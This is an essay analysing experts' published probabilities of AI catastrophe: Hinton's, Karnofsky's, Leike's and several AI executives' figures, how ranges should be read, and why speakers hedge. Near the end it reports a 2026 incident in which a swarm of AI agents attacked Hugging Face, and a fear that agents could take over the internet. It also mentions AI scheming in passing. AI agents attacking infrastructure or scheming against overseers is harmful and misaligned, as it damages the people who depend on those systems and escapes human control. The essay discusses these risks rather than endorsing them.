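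Calling someone else's estimate reasonable is a weaker claim than giving one's own. A person whose own estimate is 4 percent or 40 percent could call 10 percent reasonable. However, NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that Hinton thought it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 percent. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) fairly treats the 10 percent as a threshold he found sensible to consider, not as a prediction.

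Derbyshire then asked him to confirm he had just said that 10 percent didn't seem an unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI could kill all humans. He replied, "Yes". Her second question left out the decade, so his plainest confirmation was of an estimate with no time frame.

Later that September he returned to his old range, telling NDTV that the risk of AI causing catastrophic harm was 10 to 20 percent. He called this more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. Fakti's *Geoffrey Hinton*, which summarises his October interview with the Guardian, gives his estimate as 10 to 20 percent for human extinction "in the coming decades".

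### Whether the horizons fit together

If 10 percent within a decade was Hinton's own figure, it is hard to reconcile with his usual range of 10 to 20 percent over several decades. At a constant rate, a 10 percent chance of extinction per decade becomes about 27 percent over 30 years (1 − 0.9³), which is above that range. Thirty years is a natural period to test because many headlines attached it to the 10 to 20 percent he gave on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024.

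The table compares Hinton's statements with what a constant 10 percent per decade would imply. It includes an undated talk that Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises. The word "eventually" for the 2025 interview comes from CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* and may be a journalist's, not Hinton's.

| Occasion | Figure | Event | Horizon | At 10% per decade |
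|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2024 | 10–20%, own view above 50% | "The existential threat" | None | Depends on the period |
| CBS, spring 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control from humans | "Eventually" | Approaches 100% |
| Talk, undated | 20% | Catastrophic outcomes | 20 years | 19% |
| Newsnight, September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | A decade, in the first question | 10% |
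| Guardian, October 2026 | 10–20% | Extinction | "Coming decades" | 19% over two, 27% over three |

The 20-year figure fits almost exactly. The clash comes from the statements with longer or open horizons, and several things could remove it.

The risk may be concentrated in the next few years. On Newsnight, Hinton described two possible futures, one in which people work out how to deal with the dangers before they get out of control, and one in which they don't. If the outcome is decided once, when AI overtakes humanity, most of the risk falls around that time. With a 10 percent risk in the first decade and a 20 percent risk overall, people who survive the first decade would then face a risk of about 11 percent for all later time (10 + 0.9 × 11 is about 20). If the overall risk were also 10 percent, there would be no later risk.

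His timeline has also shortened. In March 2023 he said that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20–50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. On Newsnight he described a similar change, from 30–50 years to 10–20, and then to perhaps 10 or less. If dangerous AI arrives sooner, risk moves from later decades into this one without changing the total. But this can explain only a little of the difference between 2025 and 2026, because he already expected human-like AI in 10 years or less in April 2025, according to Nolan.

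Different events don't help, since they make the clash worse. AI could take over without killing everyone, as Christiano's figures allow, so extinction caused by a takeover has to be less likely than takeover itself. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI takes over and kills everyone within ten years, and at most a 20 percent chance that it ever takes over, at least half of all takeovers must kill everyone, and do so soon. (Some of the 10 percent could come from people using AI to make a virus, which would loosen this a little.)

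The simplest explanation is that 10 percent within a decade was not his own estimate. Derbyshire offered him Hubinger's number, and he declined to call it unreasonable. If the figure did reflect more of his own judgment, it would still fit comfortably with the independent impression he gave at METR, because at 10 percent per decade the total doesn't pass 50 percent for about 66 years. The interview doesn't make clear which explanation is right.

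### Whether to report the pooled figure

Modesty is a good reason for Hinton to report 10 to 20 percent. If people who know as much as he does reach much lower figures from the same systems, either he or they have probably made a mistake, and he has no special reason to think it's them. Most of his audience also cannot check his reasoning, so if he says 50 percent on television, many viewers will treat that as what experts think, even though the median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey said 10 percent. A pooled figure is less likely to mislead them if he is an outlier.

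Pooled figures are also easier to compare. Two people's independent impressions may differ because one is more easily alarmed or has spent years on a single argument. If both take the rest of the field's views into account, much of that difference should disappear, and what remains is more likely to come from something specific, such as estimating different events or using different dates. But this works only if the speakers say that they have pooled. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is a different kind of estimate from a figure that somebody reached from the arguments alone.

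The lower figure may be enough for Hinton's purpose. "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk", he told the Guardian in the October interview, which Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* quotes. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. Presumably you would decide the same at 50 percent. The comparison is less helpful for somebody weighing the risk against large expected benefits from AI, who might accept 10 percent and refuse 50.

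Averaging other people's views into one's own causes trouble when those people do the same. Suppose ten researchers all start at 5 percent, and one finds a strong argument that raises her own estimate to 55. She reports the average of the ten, which is 10 percent. Her colleagues mistake this for her independent view and average it with their own nine estimates of 5, which gives 5.5. If she had reported 55, they would have reached 10. Because she and her colleagues each discounted her argument, it moved them by half a percentage point instead of five.

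Agreement also isn't much evidence when everyone defers to everyone else. Hinton told CBS that he happened to agree with Musk. If Musk was one of the people whose opinions went into Hinton's range, then Hinton's range partly repeats Musk's, and a listener who hears two independent experts at 10 to 20 percent has partly counted Musk's estimate twice. The same would be true in reverse if Musk had taken his range partly from Hinton. People who defer to each other this way can keep repeating a number long after they have privately stopped believing it.

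A mixed range also deprives the public of the speaker's own opinion, which is what it asked for. People want Hinton's opinion because he helped invent the technology, and a survey is a better guide to what others think. In June 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people worried about AI relied on one-sentence statements and the authority of those who signed them. In Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* he suggested looking more closely at what those authorities believe. He thought Hinton was wrong to argue, in the New Statesman interview, that ChatGPT understands what it says and that humans have no "inner theatre" either. He also pointed out that an AI could be dangerous even if it differed from human minds in the way Hinton denied.

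Whether or not Cowen is right, he could make those objections only because Hinton had given his reasons. Nobody can challenge the 10 to 20 percent range in the same way, because it comes with no argument and most of it may reflect the views of people who never explained themselves. Including other people's views doesn't protect the figure from critics either. In October 2026 Huang attacked Hinton's warning of a 10 percent or greater risk, saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before, which would defend a guess of 50 percent as well as a guess of 10 percent.

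The case against reporting only the pooled figure therefore seems stronger than the case for it. A speaker can be modest and still give both numbers with their labels, as Hinton did at METR. The risk is that others will quote whichever number suits them. If Anyone Builds It quotes his "more than 50 percent" from 2024 and leaves out the 10 to 20 percent, while Axios gives the 10 to 20 percent as his estimate for extinction and leaves out the other. Both figures are his, but a reader who has seen only one doesn't know that the gap between them comes almost entirely from Hinton's disagreement with people he knows.

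## Very wide ranges as a statement of ignorance

Lists of p(doom) values give a range of 10 to 90 percent for both Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, and Jan Leike, then at OpenAI. That is about as wide as serious answers get. Hinton offered zero to 100, but he was laughing. Karnofsky gave his range while complaining about people who felt sure, and Leike gave his while agreeing with an interviewer.

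### Karnofsky on confident people

Karnofsky's numbers come from an August 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. He asked how developers might align transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, if they built it very soon. He called this kind of exercise a nearcast. A nearcast assumes that the technology arrives soon, in a world much like today's, so the writer doesn't have to guess, as a forecaster would, when it will arrive and what the world will look like by then.

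Even with that assumption, Karnofsky found it "far from easy" to say whether AI would take over. He mainly wanted to emphasise that he didn't have "much sympathy for someone who's highly confident" either way, meaning anyone who put the odds of takeover below 10 percent or above 90 percent.

Karnofsky's 10% and 90% are the points beyond which he starts to think other people's estimates are too confident. We can infer little from them about his own estimate, except that it presumably lies between them, since he would otherwise consider himself overconfident.

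Thomas's list in the Spectator, like the one on the SSC Podcast, leaves Leike at 10 to 90 percent but gives Karnofsky a single figure of 50 percent. It isn't clear where the 50 came from. If somebody got it by taking the midpoint of the range in this post, that was a mistake, because the ends of a range don't show where within it the true value lies.

### Leike agrees with his interviewer

Leike gave his range on the podcast of 80,000 Hours in July 2023. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a "Superalignment" team that he would lead with Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured so far. (The date of 12 July 2023 that sometimes appears next to the range looks like a mix-up of day and month, since Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse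 metric* (2023) came out on 7 December.)

Rob Wiblin asked Leike for his p(doom) and whether it had gone up or down over the past year. Leike answered neither question, saying that his answer would depend more on his current mood than on "any actual property of the world". He also said that an accurate figure would have to cover a huge number of possible futures, and that people had a lot of control over which one they got. He preferred to ask how much people could improve things.

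Wiblin then guessed that his own number was more than 10 percent and less than 90, though he hadn't spent much time pinning it down. He said a risk in that range was incredibly important to lower but not hopeless, and that his exact position in the range didn't much affect his day-to-day decisions. "That's probably the range I would give too," Leike said.

Wiblin proposed both numbers and made the argument for them. Leike had just declined to answer the question, and he might well have agreed to 5 to 95 or 20 to 80 if Wiblin had suggested that. *If Anyone Builds It* includes Wiblin's words when it quotes the exchange, but a table of names and figures can't include them.

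He may also have known more than the range conveyed. A moment later he said of his team's approach, "I think it's pretty likely going to work, actually". He was optimistic partly because language models had turned out to understand a lot about what people want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method he helped develop that trains a model on people's preferences between its answers, had also worked much better than he had hoped. He thought it was usually easier to check a solution than to find one. His team also didn't need to align a superintelligence directly, only a system about as capable as the best human alignment researchers, which could then help align its successors.

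Suppose "pretty likely" means 75 percent. If f is the chance of catastrophe when the approach fails and s is the chance when it works, the overall chance is

0.25 × f + 0.75 × s

Even if failure meant certain doom, s would have to be about 87 percent for the total to reach 90 percent. Someone who believed that would be unlikely to call the prospect "really exciting", as Leike did. If s is a more optimistic 10 percent, the total can't exceed 32.5 percent, or 46 percent if "pretty likely" means only 60 percent. On these assumptions, the total can't reach the upper half of his range.

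The weak point is the chance of catastrophe even if Leike's team succeeded. In the same interview, he said that someone else might build an unaligned system, people might misuse an aligned one, or companies might use aligned AI to maximise profits, leaving everyone else behind. If he put that chance at 40 percent, the total could reach 55 percent.

Wiblin had also just told Leike that many similarly well-informed people gave an effort like his only a slim chance. "Pretty likely" could be Leike's independent impression and the wide range his all-things-considered estimate, although he didn't say so. He was also recruiting for his team on the programme, which gave him a reason to sound optimistic. He probably did think a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, and agreed to Wiblin's range because he didn't want to argue about the number.

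When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That must have made the team's approach less likely to work there on schedule. A range of 10 to 90 percent is wide enough to stay the same after news like that.

### A bet at 30 percent

A person who gives a range of "10 to 90 percent" could mean at least three things. She could expect her credence to move within those limits as she learns more. She could be refusing to pick a number. Or she could be arguing, like Karnofsky, that nobody is entitled to be confident.

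We can tell these apart by offering her a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe (again ignoring the problem of collecting). She can buy the ticket or sell it to someone else at the same price. At $30, it makes sense to buy if her credence is above 30 percent and sell if it's below.

| Price | Expects to move within 10–90, centred on 50 | Refuses to choose | Argues against confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
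| $5 | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| $30 | Buys | Does neither | Depends on her own credence |
| $70 | Sells | Does neither | Depends on her own credence |
| $95 | Sells | Sells | Sells |

Someone who expects her credence to move can always say whether she would buy or sell, but you can't work out which from her range. Her credence today should equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up at 10 or 90, that average is 50 and she buys. If she thinks there is an 80 percent chance of ending up at 10 and a 20 percent chance of ending up at 90, it is 26 and she sells.

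She also has a reason to wait. If her credence is 50 percent, buying at $30 gives her an expected gain of $20. If she could first find out whether she'll end up at 10 or 90 percent, she would buy at 90 and gain $60, or sell at 10 and gain $20, for an average of $40. The information is therefore worth $20 to her. It would be worth nothing to someone whose credence would stay at 50 percent.

The person who refuses to choose can instead miss a sure gain. Suppose she declines to buy a ticket for $30, then declines to sell one to someone else for $70. Together the two deals would have earned her $40 whether or not there was a catastrophe. The philosopher Adam Elga made an objection of this kind in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). She could reply that she would have accepted both deals as a package, but she would have to know that the second offer was coming. Real decisions about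 AI also seldom let her abstain. If a government must decide whether to halt a training run, doing nothing means that the run goes ahead.

Someone who argues against confidence might buy or sell at $30. Karnofsky would object to a person who sold because her credence was 2 percent, but not to one who sold because it was 15 percent. His range limits what others can reasonably believe but leaves plenty of room to disagree.

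### Five to fifty, and plain fifty

Shane Legg and Emmett Shear have both given a range of 5 to 50 percent. Scott Aaronson gave the same two numbers, but he was allowing for different definitions of doom.

Legg gave his range in the 2011 LessWrong interview that TIME mentions for his prediction of a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He was quite exact about dates, also giving 10 percent by 2018 and 90 percent by 2050. About extinction, he said "I don't know" before offering his two figures, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Even so, he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

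Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch and ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, described his range that year as a wide bid-ask spread and attributed its width to his uncertainty. A bid-ask spread is the gap between the price a dealer will pay for something and the higher price he will sell it for. If Shear meant this literally, he would buy the ticket at $5 or less and sell it at $50 or more, so he would do nothing at $30, like the person who refuses to choose. But dealers also set wide spreads when they have a definite value in mind and worry that the customer knows something they don't. Shear could have put the probability at exactly 20 percent and still not wanted to trade with strangers at $19 or $21.

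Both men's ranges are also less neutral than 10 to 90 percent, which is symmetrical around 50 and so favours neither outcome. A range of 5 to 50 implies that survival is at least as likely as doom. Anyone who uses its midpoint gets 27.5 percent and sells at $30, while anyone who uses the midpoint of Leike's range gets 50 and buys. PauseAI seems to do something like this in its ranking, which places Leike between Emad Mostaque and Paul Christiano, both of whom other lists put at 50 percent.

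A single figure can also express uncertainty. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving gave a 50 percent chance of extinction if someone creates superintelligence, and presented the figure as reflecting his own uncertainty. This commits him to more than a range would, because it implies that he should buy the $30 ticket, provided that the seller refunds him if nobody ever builds superintelligence.

If someone says 50 percent simply because they don't know, the figure depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Splitting the probability evenly between extinction and survival gives 50 percent for extinction. Splitting it evenly among extinction, survival under the control of AI, and survival with humans in charge gives 33 percent, even though the person has learned nothing new. Irving has worked on AI safety for years, so his 50 percent is more likely to be where he thinks the arguments balance,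 but a listener can't tell that from the number. The range of 10 to 90 percent avoids this problem because it contains both 33 and 50, though it doesn't choose between them.

### Why listeners prefer narrow ranges

Psychologist Ilan Yaniv and statistician Dean Foster studied how people judge ranges in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995). "Graininess" means how coarse or fine an estimate is. They gave participants a factual question, two people's ranges, and the correct answer, and asked which estimate was better. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, and the estimates were 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. The answer was 159, so only the wide range contained it, but about nine in ten participants preferred the narrow one.

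Yaniv and Foster explained such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. If t is the true value, m the middle of the range and g its width, their model gives each estimate a penalty of

|t − m| / g + α × ln(g)

and people prefer the estimate with the lower one. The first part measures the error relative to how precise the estimate claimed to be. The second grows with the width, and α sets how much the listener cares about that. With α at 1, the narrow UN estimate gets 14/10 + 2.3 = 3.7 and the wide one gets 16/250 + 5.5, or about 5.6. Listeners don't forgive every miss, though. If the UN had had 180 members, the narrow estimate would have scored 5.8 and lost.

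The participants were being reasonable. Someone ordering a flagpole for each member would end up at least nine short using the narrow estimate, but would have no idea how many to order using the wide one.

People who give estimates seem to feel the same pressure. In a 1997 follow-up, Yaniv and Foster asked participants for ranges they were 95 percent sure contained the right answer, and the ranges missed it far more often than one time in 20. One explanation is overconfidence, but Yaniv and Foster suggested that people may be trying to give an informative range even when asked for a safe one.

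This is harder to apply to AI catastrophe because nobody can look up the correct probability. Listeners can't judge accuracy, the first part of the formula, so only the penalty for width is left, and a range of 10 to 90 percent always scores worse than one of 10 to 20 percent. Public figures therefore have a reason to narrow their ranges that has nothing to do with what they know. To their credit, Leike and Karnofsky resisted it, although Leike did so partly because he didn't care much about the question.

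### Whether 10 to 90 percent can be wrong

The complaint that nothing could ever show a range of 10 to 90 percent to be wrong applies equally to a range of 10 to 20 percent, or to an exact 15. Whether or not AI kills everyone, the outcome can't refute any of these estimates, because a single event can refute only a probability of 0 or 100 percent.

The difference between a single estimate and a wide range would show over many questions. Someone who gives each of a hundred unrelated events a 15 percent chance expects about 15 to happen, and 40 would suggest the estimates were wrong. A range of 10 to 90 percent for each event would look wrong only if very few or nearly all of them happened. A catastrophe that can occur at most once will never produce such a record, so critics of either kind of estimate have to challenge the reasons for it.

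If Karnofsky's range is a claim about what people can reasonably believe, it rules out many stated views. Thomas's list puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued for decades that AI will probably kill everyone, above 99 percent. Yann LeCun thinks AI is less likely to kill everyone than an asteroid is. About half of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey answered less than 10 percent. Unlike Karnofsky's question, theirs didn't assume that transformative AI comes soon, and some of them might go above 10 percent if it did. But if their answers stayed the same, Karnofsky would have little sympathy for about half of those surveyed. The old 80,000 Hours estimate of 1 to 10 percent also ends where his range begins.

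A claim that excludes so many people can be mistaken, and it needs a better argument than "nobody knows." Someone who doesn't know how a lottery machine works can still be right to put a particular ticket's chance of winning at one in millions. A defense of the 10 percent floor has to explain why AI takeover is different, for instance because there is a known mechanism by which it could happen and no proven way to prevent it. Leike's list of unsolved problems in alignment is that kind of argument, and the case for his floor is stronger than the case for reporting that floor as a measurement.

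Wiblin's defence was that the range rules out both complacency and fatalism. This works for the decision he and Leike had in mind, because spending a career on making AI safer is worthwhile at either 10 or 90 percent. But the exact figure can matter for other decisions. If a law would reduce the risk by a fifth, it would remove 2 percentage points at 10 percent and 18 at 90 percent, so a government might reasonably accept nine times the cost at the higher figure.

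Even safety researchers may need more than Wiblin's range. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* argues that people who want to prevent an AI takeover should have models that yield a rough probability of takeover. He says he constantly thinks about how the risk changes if AI systems start scheming (pretending to cooperate while pursuing other goals), or if the leading company is responsible and three years ahead of its competitors. Leike told Wiblin that he often worried about whether his team was investing in the right research areas. Estimates like the commenter's would help with that, unlike a single range for the whole future.

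## Ranges given by heads of AI companies

Heads of AI companies answer to customers, investors and regulators, so they have more reasons than Jan Leike, who ran a research team, to choose a number carefully or avoid giving one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the most useful case because he has discussed figures in public since 2023.

### Amodei's figures

In July 2023 a journalist at a Fortune conference in Utah asked Amodei whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI. Amodei guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Oreskovic 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*).

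It isn't clear what "this" covers. Earlier in the talk he had sorted the dangers by how soon they might arise. Bias and misinformation were already here, in a couple of years people might do great harm with models that were good at biology, and later AI systems that act on their own might become hard to stop. He put existential risk at the extreme end of this last group. He presumably meant something near that end, since bias was already a problem, but he didn't say so.

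That October, in The Logan Bartlett Show's podcast episode *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. This is a narrower event than things going "wrong", so its probability should be the same or lower, yet the top of his range had risen by five points. He may have become more worried over the summer, but it seems more likely that both answers were rough and that he never compared them.

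By September 2025, Amodei was giving a single number instead of a range. Jim VandeHei, head of the news site Axios, asked for his p(doom) at a summit in Washington. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, Amodei said "I really hate that term," then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100 percent, which leaves no probability for outcomes in between, so he was probably making a point on stage rather than dividing up every possible outcome.

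Emily Chang repeated the range to Amodei in a 2026 Bloomberg interview. She interviewed him at Anthropic's headquarters on 30 April, according to a photo caption in Egypt Independent, and the transcript, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), dates the programme to 10 June. Chang reminded him that he had put the chance of civilisational collapse at roughly 10 to 25 percent, and asked whether something Anthropic built could cause it. He said he hoped not, and did not dispute the figures. A minute later, both treated the upper limit as the estimate. Chang pointed out that he wouldn't board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing, and he replied, "That's right. 25% is too high."

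| Date | Figure | Event | Who said the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | Amodei |
| October 2023 | 10 to 25 percent | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Amodei |
| September 2025 | 25 percent | Things go "really, really badly" | Amodei |
| April 2026 | "roughly a 10 to 25% chance" | "civilizational collapse" | Chang |

### A lost lower limit and a vaguer event

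Amodei might have moved to 25 percent because his estimate rose. Someone in the middle of the 2023 range, at 17.5 percent, could easily have become more worried after two more years of fast progress. Or he may have shortened "10 to 25" to its more memorable end. Axios wrote in 2025 that he had given 25 percent before, although in 2023 that was only the top of his range. Chang's version slightly favours the idea that he was shortening, because if his estimate really had risen to 25, he had an easy chance to correct her. (Only slightly, since people let a lot pass in interviews.)

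His description of the event also became vaguer, going from "on the scale of civilisation" to "really, really badly", which gives almost no idea of size. The list of dangers he talks about has grown too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarises an essay he published in January 2026, which covers mass job losses, AI with the power of a nation state, terrorism, authoritarian governments, and AI companies themselves. The three groups of dangers he described in 2023 included misuse of biology but not job losses. Readers could now attach "25 percent" to any of these dangers, and headline writers have tied it both to job losses and to the end of society.

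Amodei's 25 percent figure can't cover the whole list. He wrote in the January essay that he thinks AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If that alone counted as things going really badly, his figure would have to be far above 25 percent. He may not count job losses at all, or may count them only if governments handle them badly. When Chang asked him whether so much unemployment was how revolutions start, he said this was the outcome he wanted to prevent, which fits the second possibility.

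If Amodei does count several dangers, a steady 25 percent becomes harder to interpret. If losing control of AI, an attack by people using it, and economic collapse were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 9 percent to give a 25 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.91³ is roughly 0.25). Anyone who had put loss of control alone at 25 percent would have to cut that estimate by almost two thirds to keep the same total. Amodei has never published a breakdown like this, so the number may have stayed the same while the dangers it covers changed.

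### "Grim cosmic dice"

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't attach a probability of catastrophe to either reason or say how likely he thinks such a takeover is.

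Dario Amodei gave several interviews that month. *Dario Amodei*, a profile on a site that collects interviews with executives, quotes him as saying "the world is right to be afraid of this" but does not quote a percentage.

Amodei (2026) explained part of his dislike of such figures in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recalls people imagining that building AI was like rolling "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. He thought this was wrong because the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and the right choices could make it very small.

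That is a good objection to treating 25 percent as a fact about AI, but a probability estimate can take into account how people will probably behave, as Christiano's 15 percent did. If "very small" means 2 percent and Amodei thinks there is an even chance of the right choices, his overall 25 percent implies a 48 percent risk of catastrophe after the wrong choices, since 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 48 = 25. Amodei hasn't given separate figures for good and bad choices, so it is unclear whether he thinks bad choices are likely or very dangerous.

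He told Chang that the probability came from the technology itself and from the number of countries and companies pursuing it. He said an airline can be ten times safer than its competitors and still be unable to guarantee that its planes won't crash. If five companies each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 23 percent, and making one of them ten times safer would lower it only to about 19 percent. Because one careful company can't lower the total much, he wants a "race to the top", in which competitors copy that company's practices.

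### Musk and Hinton cite each other

Elon Musk, who heads xAI, has mostly given estimates between 10 and 20 percent. At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, in March 2024, he said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent. In October that year, he told an investment conference in Riyadh that there might be a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI going bad. In February 2025, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was 20 percent.

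Musk also dropped the lower end of his range, at least on Rogan's programme. The event he described changed from the end of humanity to something "bad" and back again, while his numbers changed little. Axios summed up his position as "as high as 20%". It also quoted him as saying in July 2025, after xAI released its model Grok 4, that AI would "most likely" be good and that, if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

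Musk cited Hinton for his range in March 2024. A year later, Hinton told CBS that he agreed with Musk, so each has now cited the other for the same range. Musk may have reached the number on his own and mentioned Hinton to add authority, though his words suggest that he was adopting someone else's guess.

He gave no number in September 2026. He replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

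### Executives who avoid a figure

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also agreed with Amodei's essay without giving a probability. Nairametrics' *Anthropic CEO warns AI race is moving faster than humanity can control* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People with estimates as different as 1 percent and 50 percent could sign that statement.

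Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he has no p(doom) figure because giving one would imply a precision that doesn't exist. He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". His objection is fair against a figure like "17 percent", but much less so against a range as wide as Leike's. "Non-negligible" excludes a tiny risk but could mean either 2 percent or 40 percent.

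Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told Fridman that he was optimistic about p(doom) but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", according to Axios. These statements seem consistent only if "underlying" means the risk before people respond to it. In that case, he was separating the danger if nobody acts from the danger he expects, as Christiano did with 50 and 15 percent. Pichai gave no numbers, so it's impossible to say how much he expects the response to help.

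Ben Mann, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, gave a range of 0 to 10 percent. He probably means "under 10 percent" rather than a literal zero, since no evidence could change the mind of someone who assigned a probability of exactly zero. Amodei's range starts at 10 percent, where Mann's ends, and their colleague Evan Hubinger says over 10 percent. Mann and Amodei have presumably seen much of the same internal evidence, so either they are talking about different events or the evidence leaves a lot to individual judgment. In both cases, outsiders have no company-wide Anthropic estimate to cite.

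### Why executives hedge

The simplest explanation is that these ranges are rough guesses rounded to convenient numbers. Amodei's "maybe 10% or 20%" sounds like he picked two nearby round figures. The top of his range later rose even though he was describing a narrower event, which would be unlikely if he were measuring something. Axios said a 10 percent p(doom) inside a lab may be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty". Amodei's dislike of the term also makes more sense if he never thought the number was worth refining.

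A speaker may also give a number to show that the danger is serious, as Hinton said of his own figures. Amodei wrote his January essay as "an attempt — a possibly futile one" to jolt people awake, and Axios reported of his 2025 summit appearance that he considers candour about the risks key to a good outcome. Someone with this aim has little use for the lower end of a range, which would explain why Amodei dropped the 10 but not why he gave a range in the first place.

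Critics of Anthropic see its warnings as marketing. A claim that a product could end civilisation also advertises the product's power, and rules that follow from the warning may suit a rich company. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) argues that Amodei favours the kind of regulation his company can afford. At an event whose transcript the think tank CFR published, the host told him a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of putting its mission first "all marketing". Chang raised a similar charge about his warnings on jobs, and he answered that "the idea that this is cheap marketing is itself cheap marketing". He also told her that Anthropic had suffered enormously by holding back Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws, from general release. But he has an interest in saying so, and holding the model back brought the company a great deal of attention.

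Several things count against the marketing explanation. Jensen Huang, who sells the chips that AI companies depend on, plays the danger down, so stressing it isn't the industry's standard sales pitch. Hubinger gave his figure weeks before a stock market listing while admitting that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence aligned with human values, which would be an odd way to promote the company. Marketing might explain why Amodei talks about catastrophe at all, but an advertiser would want a vivid figure, not a wide range qualified with "maybe".

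Caution explains the hedging better, and there may be legal reasons for it. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic and OpenAI will both have to disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectuses they publish before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, and if a chief executive has said 25 percent on stage, their lawyers can compare that figure with the prospectus. Amodei last clearly volunteered a figure in September 2025, and Anthropic confidentially filed its first draft prospectus in June 2026.

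The timing fits, but it is only circumstantial evidence. Amodei already hated the term before the filing, and he has kept talking about the danger since. A lawyer who objected to "25 percent" would presumably also object to "the world is right to be afraid of this." If the company did discourage employees from giving numbers, Hubinger still gave one.

There is better evidence that Amodei worries about how warnings sound, because he says so. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asks people to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both treating doom as inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He believes that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, and that their language made a backlash inevitable. After an attack on Altman's home, Amodei told Chang that heated rhetoric could lead to bad outcomes. The commentator thezvi complained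 in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay warns readers not to take the danger too seriously or speak too plainly about it. Amodei would say that he is asking for accuracy. Either way, he thinks about how his words will be received, and this could affect the number he gives.

### Coxon's charge

When Coxon resigned in September 2026, he denied that the warnings were a stunt and said that, if anything, the public version was too mild. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately".

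If he is right, the public figures are lower than the private ones, as Hinton said his was. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, gave the charge some support. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", but stressed that he was speaking for himself. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, Coxon called the insiders' fear "completely genuine" and said they would love an international body to let them approach the technology at a reasonable pace.

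Coxon had no obvious financial motive for saying this about Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety. But he named no executive and quoted no private estimate, and someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent would be expected to express fear.

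The companies didn't answer this part of what he said. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that collects the replies, reports that Anthropic told CBS about the strength of its safeguards and that OpenAI declined to comment. Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." This sounds like a concession, but it doesn't show whether his private estimate is higher than his public one.

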